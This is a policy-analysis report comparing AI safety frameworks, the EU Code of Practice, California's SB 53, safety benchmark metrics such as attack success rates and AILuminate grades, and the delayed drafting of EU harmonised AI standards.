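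Even when two companies track the same ability, one company's threshold can't be converted into the other's. One of Anthropic's criteria for automated AI research is that AI capabilities advance, or soon will, at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, and that automation is plausibly the main cause. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, their combined growth is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9²).

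OpenAI's 2025 framework has a comparable criterion for its Critical level. It is met if AI has cut the time for a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, to a fifth of what it took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. On Anthropic's scale, fivefold speed would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. But that calculation assumes that a generation of OpenAI models measures the same thing as Anthropic's aggregate capabilities, which nobody has shown. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI compares with 2024 and Anthropic with the fastest trend it has seen over at least three generations of models. If progress tripled, Anthropic's criterion might be met and OpenAI's not. This would not show which company is more cautious, because each also has other criteria and attaches different precautions to the result.

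Outsiders cannot settle the matter by running both companies' tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists changes during the year to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons.

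The Code gives these frameworks a common format. For each of the four risks it names, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and allow a margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model. But each signatory chooses its own tiers, so the AI Office can receive two complete and well-argued frameworks that rate the same model differently.

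Singhal objects that this lets developers decide which risks other people should tolerate. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to society's values, whereas under the company frameworks developers mostly check whether a model stays within limits they set themselves. Singhal therefore considers the frameworks rules about security rather than safety. The criticism fits the company documents better than the Code, which requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, consider the systems that others may build with the model, and keep monitoring it after release. However, companies still set their own acceptance criteria under the Code.

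### References to outside standards

SB 53 could have narrowed these differences by requiring everyone to use the same standard. It instead requires a large developer's framework to show alignment with national and international standards in general, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Because the law names no specific standard, one company can cite ISO/IEC 42001, which contains no test for knowledge of weapons, while another cites the NIST framework.

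The Code is similarly open, since signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" as far as these cover its provisions. It is more specific about protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need in order to copy the model. Signatories must explain how far their protection aligns with international standards or other guidance, such as a report on securing weights by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic also uses RAND's security levels. The Code describes one type of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an operation, with no prior access to the company. Companies' security plans are easier to compare than their capability thresholds because the plans can refer to the same scale and the same attacker.

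Signatories to the EU GPAI Code of Practice need help interpreting it. The Code devotes two pages to how companies should allocate responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and check that risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist.

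Standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are at an earlier stage. NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 to address how agents identify themselves, what they may do and which protocols they use to communicate. A bank, for instance, needs to know whose agent is requesting a transfer and whether the customer authorised it. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviewed the initiative in April 2026, together with other NIST and ISO documents. It found that they set out what organisations should control, but not when a running system should check for approval or how it should block an unsafe action.

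TC260's framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its main text covers the misuse of identities and permissions, errors in planning, compromised tools, and false or stolen memories. The material on identities and permissions overlaps directly with NIST's work, so the two bodies could set different rules for how the same agent proves its identity.

### Which differences are conflicts

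Most of the work these rules add is duplication. The company would have to report the break-in to as many as three authorities. New York could reduce some of this duplication, because its new office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

California's SB 53 and Anthropic's policy use "catastrophic risk" differently. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic uses the phrase in what it calls its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would qualify under SB 53 but possibly not under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic covers the statutory definition in a separate compliance document,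 which avoids a breach of the law but leaves two of its documents using the same term differently.

The computation thresholds and reporting deadlines differ in strictness. A developer that follows the European rules for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations breaks no law in California. A report filed within 72 hours meets every deadline except the two-day and 24-hour limits.

None of these documents sets a common level of acceptable risk or a common test for dangerous abilities. California's list of catastrophic risks also omits harmful manipulation, which the Code includes, so a developer not subject to EU law may face no rule covering a model that misleads voters on a large scale.

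None of the differences is a contradiction. The rules on stopping come closest. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, whereas Anthropic has withdrawn its unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic can still follow both documents, because it remains free to pause without having promised to. The Code also requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, which could conflict with American rules on classified information, but it makes an exception for redactions that national security law requires.

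The Chinese framework conflicts more openly with American policy. One risk to AI that it lists is countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An American chipmaker that obeys its government's export controls therefore contributes to what TC260 considers a safety risk. The chipmaker still does not face conflicting obligations, because the framework is guidance and does not require foreign firms to sell.

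## Safety benchmarks that measure different things under one name

Most rules on AI safety require developers to test their systems but let them choose the tests. MLCommons (2026), an industry-backed non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, points out that ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not specify the metrics that would show whether a model stays within acceptable risk. MLCommons, which also contributes to ISO's 42119 series on AI testing, describes a division of labour in which bodies such as ISO set objectives and benchmark developers turn them into numbers. This arrangement depends on benchmark developers measuring the same thing when they use the same name, and often they do not.

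A benchmark is a set of test tasks together with a metric, the rule that turns the results into a number. A judge, which can be a person, a program that looks for keywords or another AI model, decides whether each answer counts as a success or a failure. Suppose a benchmark contains 200 requests for help with fraud, and the metric is the share of harmful answers. If the judge marks 30 answers as harmful, the model scores 15 per cent. A stricter judge might mark 50 of the same answers as harmful, raising the score to 25 per cent although the model has not changed.

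Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which researchers had used only 12 to evaluate the most advanced models by March 2024. For their own suite, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

### Shared labels

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. One sheet describes each benchmark, including its task, size, languages and licence. Another lists each metric, with a formula where possible and a note on how it departs from the usual definition. Solanke rates only 7 benchmarks as popular, which roughly means that researchers treat them as a community standard or cite them heavily. Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 are only in English and 137 have code repositories that Solanke classes as stale.

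The metric sheet contains several familiar labels that cover different measurements.

| Label | What different benchmarks count |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct moderation labels (GuardEval), correct short factual answers (SimpleQA) or obedience to explicit rules (RuLES) |
| Safety score | Keeping forbidden information secret (NESSiE), safety for a particular user (CASTLE) or weighted medical safety (MedSafetyBench) |
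| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests (SafetyPrompts), refusing harmless ones (OR-Bench) or abstaining when uncertain (T3) |
| Attack success | All successful attacks, only distinct strategies, the severity of the result or the improvement after a defence |

A refusal rate of 95 per cent can be good or terrible, depending on whether the requests are harmful. NESSiE deals with this by pairing tasks. In one, the model must withhold information from someone who has no right to it, and in the other it must give information to someone who does. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score but zero on the joint metric, which counts a pair only if the model gets both tasks right. The joint score can also be much lower than the score on either task. A model that gets each task right in 80 per cent of pairs may get both right in as few as 60 per cent.

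Solanke's evidence shows that some benchmarks use the same label for different measures, but not how common this is. The catalogue groups examples by label, and Solanke acknowledges that a full count of such labels would make the case stronger. Some of the examples are harmless, since few readers would confuse accuracy on trivia questions with accuracy in content moderation. "Safety score" is more likely to mislead, because a buyer may take it as a rating of the whole product.

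Solanke proposes that every benchmark release should state exactly what each metric means, which judge it uses, how it combines results and where it departs from standard definitions. Outsiders can also audit a benchmark question by question to find out which abilities it tests, using Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026.

### Ten per cent or 41 per cent

Attack success rate is a common measure of how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around its safeguards. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful prompts and tries each one five times. Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. Counted per attempt, the attack success rate is 10 per cent, or about 50 successes in 500 attempts. Counted per prompt, an attack succeeds if at least one of the five attempts does:

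1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent.

Both figures are correct. The first is more relevant to a user who asks once, and the second to an attacker who keeps trying.

Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the successes are distributed across prompts. If the attacks always work on the same 10 prompts and never on the other 90, both rates are 10 per cent. If 50 successes fall on 50 different prompts, the rate per prompt is 50 per cent. The judge also affects both rates. In the original example, a judge who misses half the successes at random would report 5 per cent per attempt and 23 per cent per prompt.

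The AI management and risk standards described in earlier sections set no limit on attack success rate. ISO/IEC 42001 does not say how to count attacks, so it cannot contradict another standard on that point. Disagreement between benchmarks is therefore not evidence that these standards conflict, but it does mean that two suppliers can hold the same certificate and report test results that a customer cannot compare. If a standard did require an attack success rate below 20 per cent without defining it, a supplier could pass its own test at 10 per cent and fail its customer's at 41 per cent. The AI Act's requirement to define metrics and thresholds before testing does not solve this, since two providers could both commit to 20 per cent and then count differently.

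### Risk without severity

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared benchmark practice with safety engineering. They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. By their count, 81 per cent of the benchmarks test only for risks that researchers have already identified and defined, and only two look for entirely unforeseen risks. They also found that 68 per cent test a single exchange, although many harms develop over a longer conversation.

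Most benchmarks also leave out severity, which is part of the engineering definition of risk. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels, for instance with earlier research or an industry standard.

Yu and colleagues suggest relating pass-or-fail rates to actual use by multiplying a model's failure rate by the real-world frequency of the request. Suppose a model helps with 2 per cent of fraud requests, which make up 1 in 1,000 of its queries, and with 20 per cent of requests about poisons, which make up 1 in 100,000. The model's benchmark failure rate is ten times higher for poisons, but per million queries it would help with fraud about 20 times and with poisons about twice. A developer would still need to weigh severity, because helping with two poison requests may do more harm than helping with 20 fraud requests.

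They also built a demonstration benchmark on American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the researchers put its share of use at 59 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Anthropic's. These estimates are rough and rely on assumed usage rather than counts of injured people. A language model graded the answers, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77 per cent of a sample of 30.

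### A different meaning of reliability

Because AI agents act through software tools, their failures can do more damage than a bad answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

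- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result;
- robustness, whether performance holds up when conditions change;
- predictability, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

Accuracy rose over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did.

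Rabanser and colleagues took the four aspects from aviation, nuclear power, car safety and other industries, but they use "reliability" differently from engineers, who mean the probability of failure-free operation. To calculate that probability, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and in what conditions it will operate. The researchers argue that nobody has settled any of these for AI agents. They therefore offer a working set of measurements rather than a new definition, and expect formal theory to develop alongside it.

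The metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1 because its behaviour never varies, though an engineer would call it completely unreliable. The researchers separate reliability from capability on purpose, since an operator can plan around an agent that always fails at the same tasks. Even so, a contract that demanded "high reliability" would mean something different to an aircraft manufacturer and to an agent developer who used this metric.

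Rabanser and colleagues' safety score is closer to engineering practice, because it multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 10 per cent of tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits high-severity violations in 1 per cent scores 0.99. The second agent scores higher, but an airline might well prefer the first if the second's violations include leaking passengers' data. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters, but the safety score can also hide them because it is itself an average.

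Results also depend on which version of a benchmark researchers use. An earlier study found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On this smaller set, accuracy rose for all models, and many also appeared more predictable because the flawed tasks had penalised confident correct answers. Two reports of a "τ-bench score" may therefore refer to different sets of tasks.

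### AILuminate

AILuminate is MLCommons' attempt at a common safety benchmark for chatbots. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which covers twelve hazard categories:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy;
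- hazards that depend on the context: sexual content and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections.

In AILuminate, "safety" mainly means not giving a harmful answer to someone who seeks one. In the agent study, it means not causing damage while doing a legitimate task. An agent that refuses to explain how to build a bomb but deletes a customer's booking by mistake could do well on AILuminate and badly in the agent study.

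The MLCommons benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for official tests. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Several AI models together judge whether each answer violates the written rules, and people check a small sample. The score is the percentage of answers that violate the rules, and the grade depends mostly on how that percentage compares with a reference system's. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores.

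| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

A relative grade encourages progress but makes a poor threshold for a contract. If the reference system violates the rules in 15 per cent of its answers and a chatbot does so in 10 per cent, the chatbot is graded Good. If a better reference system later reaches 5 per cent, the same chatbot is graded Fair. The grade also hides the absolute rate. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of resistance to attacks, Good means that between 7.7 and 23.1 per cent of answers violate the rules.

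Of the 39 systems in the draft jailbreak test, 35 received a lower grade under attack than in normal use, 6 of them by two grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that safety performance dropped for every model tested. Both can be true, because a score can get worse without changing the grade.

Ghosh and colleagues list many weaknesses themselves. The judge models often mark acceptable answers as violations, and the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade. Using the same judge for the reference system only partly solves this. The prompts include no sustained conversations or attacks by experts. The rules follow American cultural norms and were written without the public consultation that formal standards bodies normally hold. MLCommons also keeps secret which judge models it uses and how it combines their verdicts. This makes cheating harder but prevents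 outsiders from checking how the written rules work in practice.

The rule on specialised advice shows how narrow a safety metric can be. Judges check only whether an answer contains advice and whether it has a disclaimer, not whether the advice is right. A chatbot that gave the correct dose of the painkiller from the earlier example without a disclaimer would fail, while one that recommended 500 milligrams for a 10-kilogram child, more than three times the correct dose, could pass by adding "consult a doctor".

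The benchmark's version labels are not entirely consistent. MLCommons lists the safety test as version 1.0, but insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported a version 1.1 in February 2025. The same MLCommons page lists Chinese as available in one place and as in development in another. The jailbreak test is still listed as a 0.5 draft, although MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for early 2026. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models benchmarked across the family and names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the contributors to the working group.

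In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme that would turn benchmark results into a simple risk label for managers and buyers. It also encouraged organisations to start using its benchmarks when assessing suppliers. But it warns that the judge's error rates in the draft jailbreak test are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

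## How the EU came to write its own AI standards

The European Union is the best-documented case of how differences between AI standards arose, partly because a complaint to the European Ombudsman led the European Commission to explain its conduct in writing. The Commission asked for standards while the AI Act was still a proposal, and later judged the best-known international candidate unsuitable. The European committee drafting the standards missed two deadlines, and its governing boards then changed the usual procedure to save time. By December 2026 one of the requested standards had legal effect, and the EU had postponed the duties that the rest will support.

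### A request ahead of the law

On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas. The deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, therefore had just under two years, and during the first year legislators were still changing the proposal it worked from.

In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request. The decision kept the ten subjects, aligned the requirements with the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

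That left ten weeks, and a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft, can take longer than that by itself. The enquiry on a JTC 21 draft about the skills of AI ethicists ran for twelve weeks that autumn. Any draft that had not reached enquiry by June was bound to be late, and the draft on quality management was not ready until October.

The Commission said it extended the deadline because the subject was complex and new. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, that bringing fundamental rights into a product-safety law might appear to be "a new challenge" for harmonised standards (European Commission, 2025).

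### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Adopting international standards would have saved much of this work, and EU law encourages it. Under the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC are to take into account existing international standards that are consistent with EU values, fundamental rights and interests. The 2025 request allows them to base a harmonised standard fully or partly on an ISO or IEC text only if its definitions, objectives and requirements are consistent with the Act.

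The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management requirement because of the differences in risk and objectives described earlier. The Commission named no other international standard as unsuitable in its reply.

Other international projects stayed on the list. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, is a joint project led by SC 42, the international AI committee. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the standard may support at least part of the Act's record-keeping requirement if the Commission approves it. Two documents on natural language processing are also joint projects.

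This pattern somewhat supports the Commission's explanation. A log records much the same events whether it is meant to protect a company or the public, whereas a risk assessment depends heavily on whose losses count. If the Commission had only wanted European texts, it would have had little reason to consider an international one on logging. But the evidence is weak, because JTC 21 is also writing its own standard that covers logging, along with transparency and human oversight.

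CEN and CENELEC may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard. They held an enquiry on doing so early in 2026, with no plan to harmonise it under the AI Act. If they adopt it, a company could choose between two European standards for managing AI, only one of which gives a presumption of conformity.

### The review of February 2025

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials, including staff of its Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft harmonised standards using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. An instruction to test a hiring filter "sufficiently", for example, would fail because each provider could decide what is sufficient. The officials found problems with the standards' technical detail, structure and scope, and with the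 connections between them.

Under one item on the checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. This is hard to apply to a quality management system, which consists largely of requirements for the company. The Commission later accepted the European standard on quality management anyway, so it evidently did not apply this item literally.

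Seven Commission officials are also registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. The Commission says this helps to identify problems early. When it relied on outside consultants to assess finished standards, it often had to reject the standards or ask for revisions.

### The measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC supervise the standards programme. On 30 September 2025 they postponed new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted a further package of measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

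Normally a working group writes the draft, and after the enquiry the committee deals with the comments before a formal vote. The package changed this in two ways:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

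Suppose a national body votes for a draft but points out that a test in the draft gives different results in different laboratories. Under the normal procedure, the committee could fix the test, and the national body could vote against the final text if it did not. Under the accelerated procedure, the national body would have no second vote, and the faulty test could appear in the published standard. The Commission could still refuse to cite that standard.

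Some JTC 21 experts objected. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took their concerns into account.

### Was it still consensus?

Peter Brown, in a commentary for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that the European bodies abandoned consensus under pressure from the Commission and gave the work to a smaller, less accountable group. Brown writes that standards created only to implement one region's law could isolate that region's market and conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines. Standards bodies outside Europe cannot vote on European standards that affect their exporters, while European bodies can vote both in Europe and in the international committee.

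Brown also reports that SC 42 responded by pausing "parallel development", the arrangement under which the international and European committees work on a text together. If so, the pause did not stop all joint work, since the enquiry on the logging standard was still running as a joint project in February 2026.

CEN-CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the drafting group only helps to consolidate texts. They say they consulted institutional partners and the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standardisation. They also say JTC 21 has the widest participation of any European work on AI standards.

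The charge that they abandoned consensus is overstated. ISO holds a final vote only if the committee makes technical changes after the main vote, so publishing after a single successful vote is not unusual. Deciding in advance to set aside comments to meet a deadline was unusual. The use of a drafting group is also harder to defend than skipping the final vote, because experts who receive a nearly finished text have less influence than those who write it.

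The first enquiry after the decision showed that national bodies could still block a draft. JTC 21's working group had agreed unanimously on the quality management draft, prEN 18286. In the enquiry, which closed in January 2026, the draft failed both tests for approval because too few countries supported it and those countries represented too small a share of the population. National bodies and other stakeholders submitted 1,288 comments. The draft could therefore no longer be published without a formal vote, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in March to consider disputed responses. The result is weak evidence about the small drafting group, however, because the working group had finished that draft itself.

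### Who sits on the committee

Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 JTC 21 members, of whom 55 per cent represented companies (54) or consultancies (24) and 9 per cent represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission cites a spring 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

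The two results are less contradictory than they look. The survey received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants. If 74 respondents, just over half, came from outside industry and all 49 non-respondents worked for companies, the non-industry share of eligible participants would be 38 per cent. The two studies may also use different categories. One could count a self-employed consultant as a consultancy and the other as an independent.

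Outsiders cannot easily find out who employs the experts drafting the standards. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's affiliations. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents with this information.

The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. But the Commission could require experts to disclose their employers without excluding those who have a conflict of interest. Its objection to disclosure is weaker, since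 it says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

Civil society does have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU funds part of this work through annual operating grants, which cover all subjects, not just AI. They average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC.

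### One standard in force

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC announced its publication at the end of the month. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later. The first deadline had passed about eighteen months earlier.

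The Parliament's timeline lists all the other requested standards as still in development in October 2026.

| Subject | Document | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Working group sent its final draft to the Commission in early 2026, before enquiry |
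| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Working group scheduled the same step for February 2026 |
| Data sets and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Working group aimed to send drafts to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Draft specification | Commission received it for preview by November 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft standard | In development |

The request expires on 28 February 2027, but prEN 18228 is not expected to be published until March 2027, so the Commission may have to extend the request again. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, and refers their providers to the Code of Practice.

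### The Digital Omnibus

The delay also led the EU to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation's text (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The Council of the EU (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June and its own decision to 29 June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied.

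The duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If prEN 18228 appears in March 2027 and takes as long to be cited, providers of hiring filters will still have only about six months to adapt before the duties begin. Another failed enquiry could take up most of that time.

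Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects more to how much the Act demands of high-risk systems, which more time does not change. The postponement is more useful to a provider held up by the missing standards, provided that JTC 21 finishes them.

### Law, delay and control

Time pressure can explain the October 2025 measures, but not the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. Adopting a published standard would have been quicker than writing a new one, and the Commission had already set out its objections in 2024. Writing European standards added to the workload, and the resulting delay then strained relations with the international committee.

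The Commission's stated reason for rejecting the international standard is also easy to check, because the two definitions of risk are public and do differ. The Commission may still have had other motives. Brown believes it wants closer control over standards and prefers European ones even where international ones would serve. The Commission gave its fullest account in answer to a complaint, when it had reason to emphasise legal necessity. Either the legal concern or the wish for control would have led it to reject ISO/IEC 42001, so this decision alone is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

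The EU's experience is not a guide to what other regions will do. Under EU law, following a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act requirements it covers, so a mismatch between the standard's definition of risk and the Act's becomes a legal problem. California asks large AI developers only to show alignment with standards in general. No presumption of conformity depends on the definition there, so a Californian regulator could leave the same mismatch alone for years.

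### The proposal to reform the system

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 missed its own deadline, but it took about three years and five months from request to citation. If the Commission measures the average the same way, that is faster than both the current average and the new target.

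The proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself when suitable standards are not ready. The AI Act already allows them. In its 12 February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any for AI but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

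Common specifications would make it easier to keep definitions consistent with the Act, because the Commission would control the text. They would also bypass the national votes that stopped prEN 18286 and could move European rules further from the ISO/IEC standards that companies use elsewhere.

In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. Adach writes that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software. The proposal would let more standards organisations contribute, allow wider use of outside technical specifications and create a Chief Standardisation Officer. It would also allow interim results to support conformity, so a provider might not have to wait for the final standard.

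Opening the system to more organisations could reduce duplication if the EU accepts a suitable text from a body such as IEEE instead of commissioning another. It could also bring more overlapping documents into EU law unless someone checks them against each other. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from the association SMEunited, warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal's text.

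### The Ombudswoman's decision

In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how standards bodies produce them. But in the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the EU's Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of harmonised standards when treating them as part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. She asked how the Commission could deny responsibility for the standards bodies' work.

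The Commission replied that the quotation left out its mention of its power to approve or reject the finished texts. It now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but insisted that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content.

The two sides also disagreed about when the public may see a standard. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, which happens after the committee has settled the text. It also argues that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. People can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but they cannot follow the committee's discussions that led to it.

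The decision of 25 November 2026 largely favoured the Commission. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised that request two days later. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, so any change depends on how hard the Commission presses them.

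## What standard writers and companies say about the causes

Researchers have interviewed people who write AI standards and companies that expect to follow them. The interviewees describe motives and working conditions that don't appear in the published texts, but most of them have a stake in the outcome.

### Who does the work in JTC 21

*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a French doctoral thesis, reports interviews with 16 experts from JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. Gornet and a fellow researcher interviewed them between April and October 2024 and asked how they came to standards work, how they negotiate and what they would change. The experts included academics, consumer representatives and people from small firms, large technology companies and public authorities. Ten had joined through the French standards body, so French experience weighs heavily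 in the results.

Gornet also joined the working group on foundational and societal aspects and classified its 218 registered members. Three in four came from outside government and universities, and transnational companies accounted for almost a third. France had 49 members, Germany 25 and the United Kingdom 20. One interviewee estimated that about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups and said the rest only read the documents and reported to their employers.

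Standards bodies do not pay these experts. A large company can assign staff full time and cover their travel, but the owner of a small firm told Gornet they spent 300 hours a year on one working group. An academic who followed both the European and the international committee had up to 11 hours of meetings a week. Some were late at night in Europe because the international committee's secretariat is in the United States. Academics also get little career credit because standards do not name their authors.

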